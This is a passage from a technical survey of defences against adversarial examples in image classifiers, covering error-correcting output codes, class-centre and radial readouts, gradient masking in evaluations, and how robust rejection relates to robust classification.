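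Sixteen ordinary networks gave no protection, so the number of networks can't explain the 26.4%. The code alone can't explain it either, since the result falls to 1.4% when groups of four bits share features. This fits the calculation with gradients, in which a code helps only if its bits respond to different changes in the input. The number of wrong bits in attacked images fits it too. Any two of the 16-bit codewords differ in at least eight positions, so an attack needs at least four wrong bits. With shared features, attacked images most often had eight wrong bits, enough to turn one codeword into another. With separate networks, the counts were more spread out, with a small peak near four.

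Longer codes correct more errors but did slightly worse here. Philippon and Gagné suggest that the bits of their 16-bit code had more distinct tasks.

A comparison is missing between the bit networks and ten separate networks that each recognise one digit or object, with the same loss and training. The ten networks would use a one-hot code, so this would show what the longer codewords add. In the existing comparison, the ordinary networks also had a different loss and fewer training epochs.

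The 26.4% is only an upper bound. Counting any error PGD found during its search, instead of only an error at the last step, was enough to lower the figure from 41.1% to 26.4%. To check for gradient masking, Philippon and Gagné increased the perturbation limit to 0.08, and accuracy fell to about zero for all their models. This rules out the kind of anomaly seen on MNIST, but it doesn't prove that the search at 0.031 found every error.

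They then added adversarial training. Training each bit's network on perturbations aimed at that network raised accuracy at 0.031 to 41.6%, and to 44.2% with a stronger attack during training. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 80.7% and 75.2%, respectively. Training on perturbations aimed at the whole ensemble gave only 34–36%. An attack on the ensemble needs to change only a few bits, so the other networks learn little from it.

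These results don't show that a code improves on adversarial training alone, because the experiment didn't include an adversarially trained network with an ordinary readout. Verma and Swami's table includes one that kept 47.0% accuracy at the same perturbation limit, but that network was much larger and was tested differently. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as robust in practice but hard to scale to larger models and limited to the kinds of perturbation used in training. According to the same paper, no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

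### Learned codes

*Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) learns its codewords from the data, whereas the codes so far were fixed before training. It first trains networks to give similar outputs for two altered copies of an image, and penalises bits that duplicate one another. It then averages the outputs for each class to get that class's codeword. The decoder picks the codeword with the highest cosine similarity to the network output.

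On CIFAR-10, three variants of this method kept 2.4%, 3.2% and 14.5% accuracy under PGD. An ordinary network kept 0%, and a network with similar pretraining but an ordinary readout kept 0.06%. The variant that kept 14.5% takes its codewords from another variant and trains a new network to match them. It was also the most robust on traffic signs, with 13.0%, but it classified only 57.9% of the unperturbed signs correctly, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. The other two variants did worse on the signs than the pretrained network with an ordinary readout.

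Chou and Chen don't state the perturbation size or how many search steps they used, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Philippon and Gagné. They also didn't run an adaptive test. One variant's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.8% under a weaker test that takes only one gradient step, but 3.2% under PGD. The results may fall further under a test designed for the cosine decoder.

### Prototypes, simplex centres and radial functions

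The Max-Mahalanobis defence of Pang and colleagues trains a network to place the features of each class near a fixed centre, then picks the class with the nearest centre. The centres are the corners of a regular simplex. As with simplex weights, their wide spacing helps only if training doesn't also make the feature map steeper.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031. Accuracy under a standard test was 24%. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which gives each other class a softmax probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is also zero.

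Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't move any border, but it lowered the measured accuracy to 18%, so part of the apparent robustness came from the test. When Tramèr and colleagues used the distances to the centres directly, accuracy fell below 0.5%. The accuracy of ordinary networks also falls to about zero at this perturbation limit, so the result shows almost no gain from the centres.

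A radial-basis readout gives each class the score exp(−γ‖h − pᵢ‖²), where h is the feature vector and pᵢ the prototype. If γ is the same for every class, the nearest prototype has the largest score, so the class regions are the same as with the plain prototype readout and only the gradients change. For γ = 1, the slope of the score at a distance of 5 from the prototype is about 10⁻¹⁰. A gradient-based test of the scores can therefore fail in the same way as the first test of the Max-Mahalanobis defence, even though the border has not moved. If γ differs between classes, the borders are curved, but how far an attacker can move the features still depends on the hidden layers.

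### The same features with another readout

In all these experiments, the hidden layers changed along with the readout. If the hidden layers stay fixed, a new readout can still move the borders, but moving a border away from one input can bring it closer to another. In the example network, raising C's offset from −1 to −0.5 increases the robust radius at (3, 0.5) from 1.06 to 1.41, but reduces it at (2, 2), which belongs to B, from 0.71 to 0.35.

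Changing the readout cannot fix every error. If two inputs have the same features, every readout of those features gives them the same decision, including a decision to reject. For example, if a small perturbation gives a picture of a cat exactly the same features as an ordinary picture of a dog, any readout that classifies the dog correctly will also classify the altered cat as a dog.

Tramèr and colleagues found a similar case in a defence by Li and colleagues, which combines a generative classifier with a detector of unusual inputs. For CIFAR-10, both use features from a VGG network. Small perturbations could bring an image's features so close to those of an image from another class that, in every trial, the classifier mislabelled the altered image and the detector did not flag it.

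In *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023) compare codes on fixed features, but only for unperturbed inputs. They trained linear classifiers on raw MNIST pixels and tried all 3.6 million ways to assign ten codewords to the ten digits. For one 8-bit code, accuracy ranged from about 77% to 88.5%. So if an experiment tries only one assignment per code, a code could look better just because its assignment was lucky.

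The best assignments gave similar codewords to similar classes, which made the individual bits easier to learn. This might reduce robustness, because the codewords of the most easily confused classes would differ in the fewest bits. Hadamard codes largely avoid this problem because all their codewords are equally far apart.

A controlled test of the readout's effect on robustness would freeze the hidden layers, fit several readouts to the same features and compare the robust radii. On a small ReLU network, an exact verifier could compute the radii without gradients, so gradient masking couldn't distort the comparison.

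### Rejecting suspicious inputs

Rejecting an input looks easier than classifying it correctly, because the readout only has to detect that something is wrong. Verma and Swami's code ensemble seemed suited to this. Its highest class probability was below 0.9 for 99.9% of random-noise images, compared with 40.4% for softmax on CIFAR-10. Rejecting inputs below 0.9 would therefore exclude almost all such noise.

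The limit doesn't work against an attacker who aims for high confidence. Zhang and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 network perturbed images that it assigned to the wrong class with an average probability of 0.993. The average for unperturbed images was 0.908. The typical change per pixel value rose from 3.0 to 4.3 grey levels, and the attack's success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7%.

Tramèr and colleagues ask readers, as an exercise, whether a code network would be more robust if it accepted only exact codewords. The probabilities measured by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this would not have stopped most of their successful attacks. In a 16-bit Hadamard code, an output with one wrong bit has an inner product of 14 with the nearest codeword and, for most positions of the wrong bit, an inner product of 2 with about five of the nine rivals. Verma and Swami's formula then gives the nearest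 class a probability of about 14/24, or 0.58. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.993, which is possible only if almost all the outputs were very close to exact codewords.

Another approach is to accept a class only if several networks agree on it. Buffer Zones, one of the defences that Mahmood and colleagues tested, requires a unanimous vote among networks that each receive a differently transformed version of the image. Its designers acknowledge that it loses much accuracy on unperturbed images.

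### Robust rejection and robust classification

Florian Tramèr's 2022 reduction limits how much easier robust classification can become when a classifier is allowed to reject inputs. Suppose such a classifier is robust at x up to a distance ε, meaning that it accepts x with the right class and either gives the right class or rejects everywhere within ε of x. We can use it to build a classifier without rejection. Given an input z, the new classifier looks for any accepted point within ε/2 of z and returns that point's class.

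If z is within ε/2 of x, the search always finds an accepted point, because x itself is one. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 from z and therefore at most ε from x, so its class is right. So the new classifier is robust at x up to ε/2.

The construction also works in reverse. Suppose a classifier is robust at x up to ε/2, and we add a rule that rejects any input with a differently classified point within ε/2 of it. The rule accepts x, because every point within ε/2 of x has the same class as x. Now suppose some z within ε of x has the wrong class. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both and has the right class, so the rule rejects z.

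The factor of two has a geometric explanation. Two inputs from different classes, a distance d apart, can't both have a robust radius above d/2. But a readout that rejects everything except those two inputs protects each of them at every distance below d, because it rejects the whole gap between them. This would also make it useless on new images.

The reduction ignores computing time. Finding an accepted point near z may take as long as exact verification, so a fast detector doesn't necessarily give a fast classifier. But the reduction still helps us judge claims about detectors. If a detector gave 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 0.062, some classifier without rejection would have at least 60% for perturbations of up to 0.031. A detector therefore needs an especially careful adaptive test if its claimed robustness implies a far better classifier than anyone has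 built.
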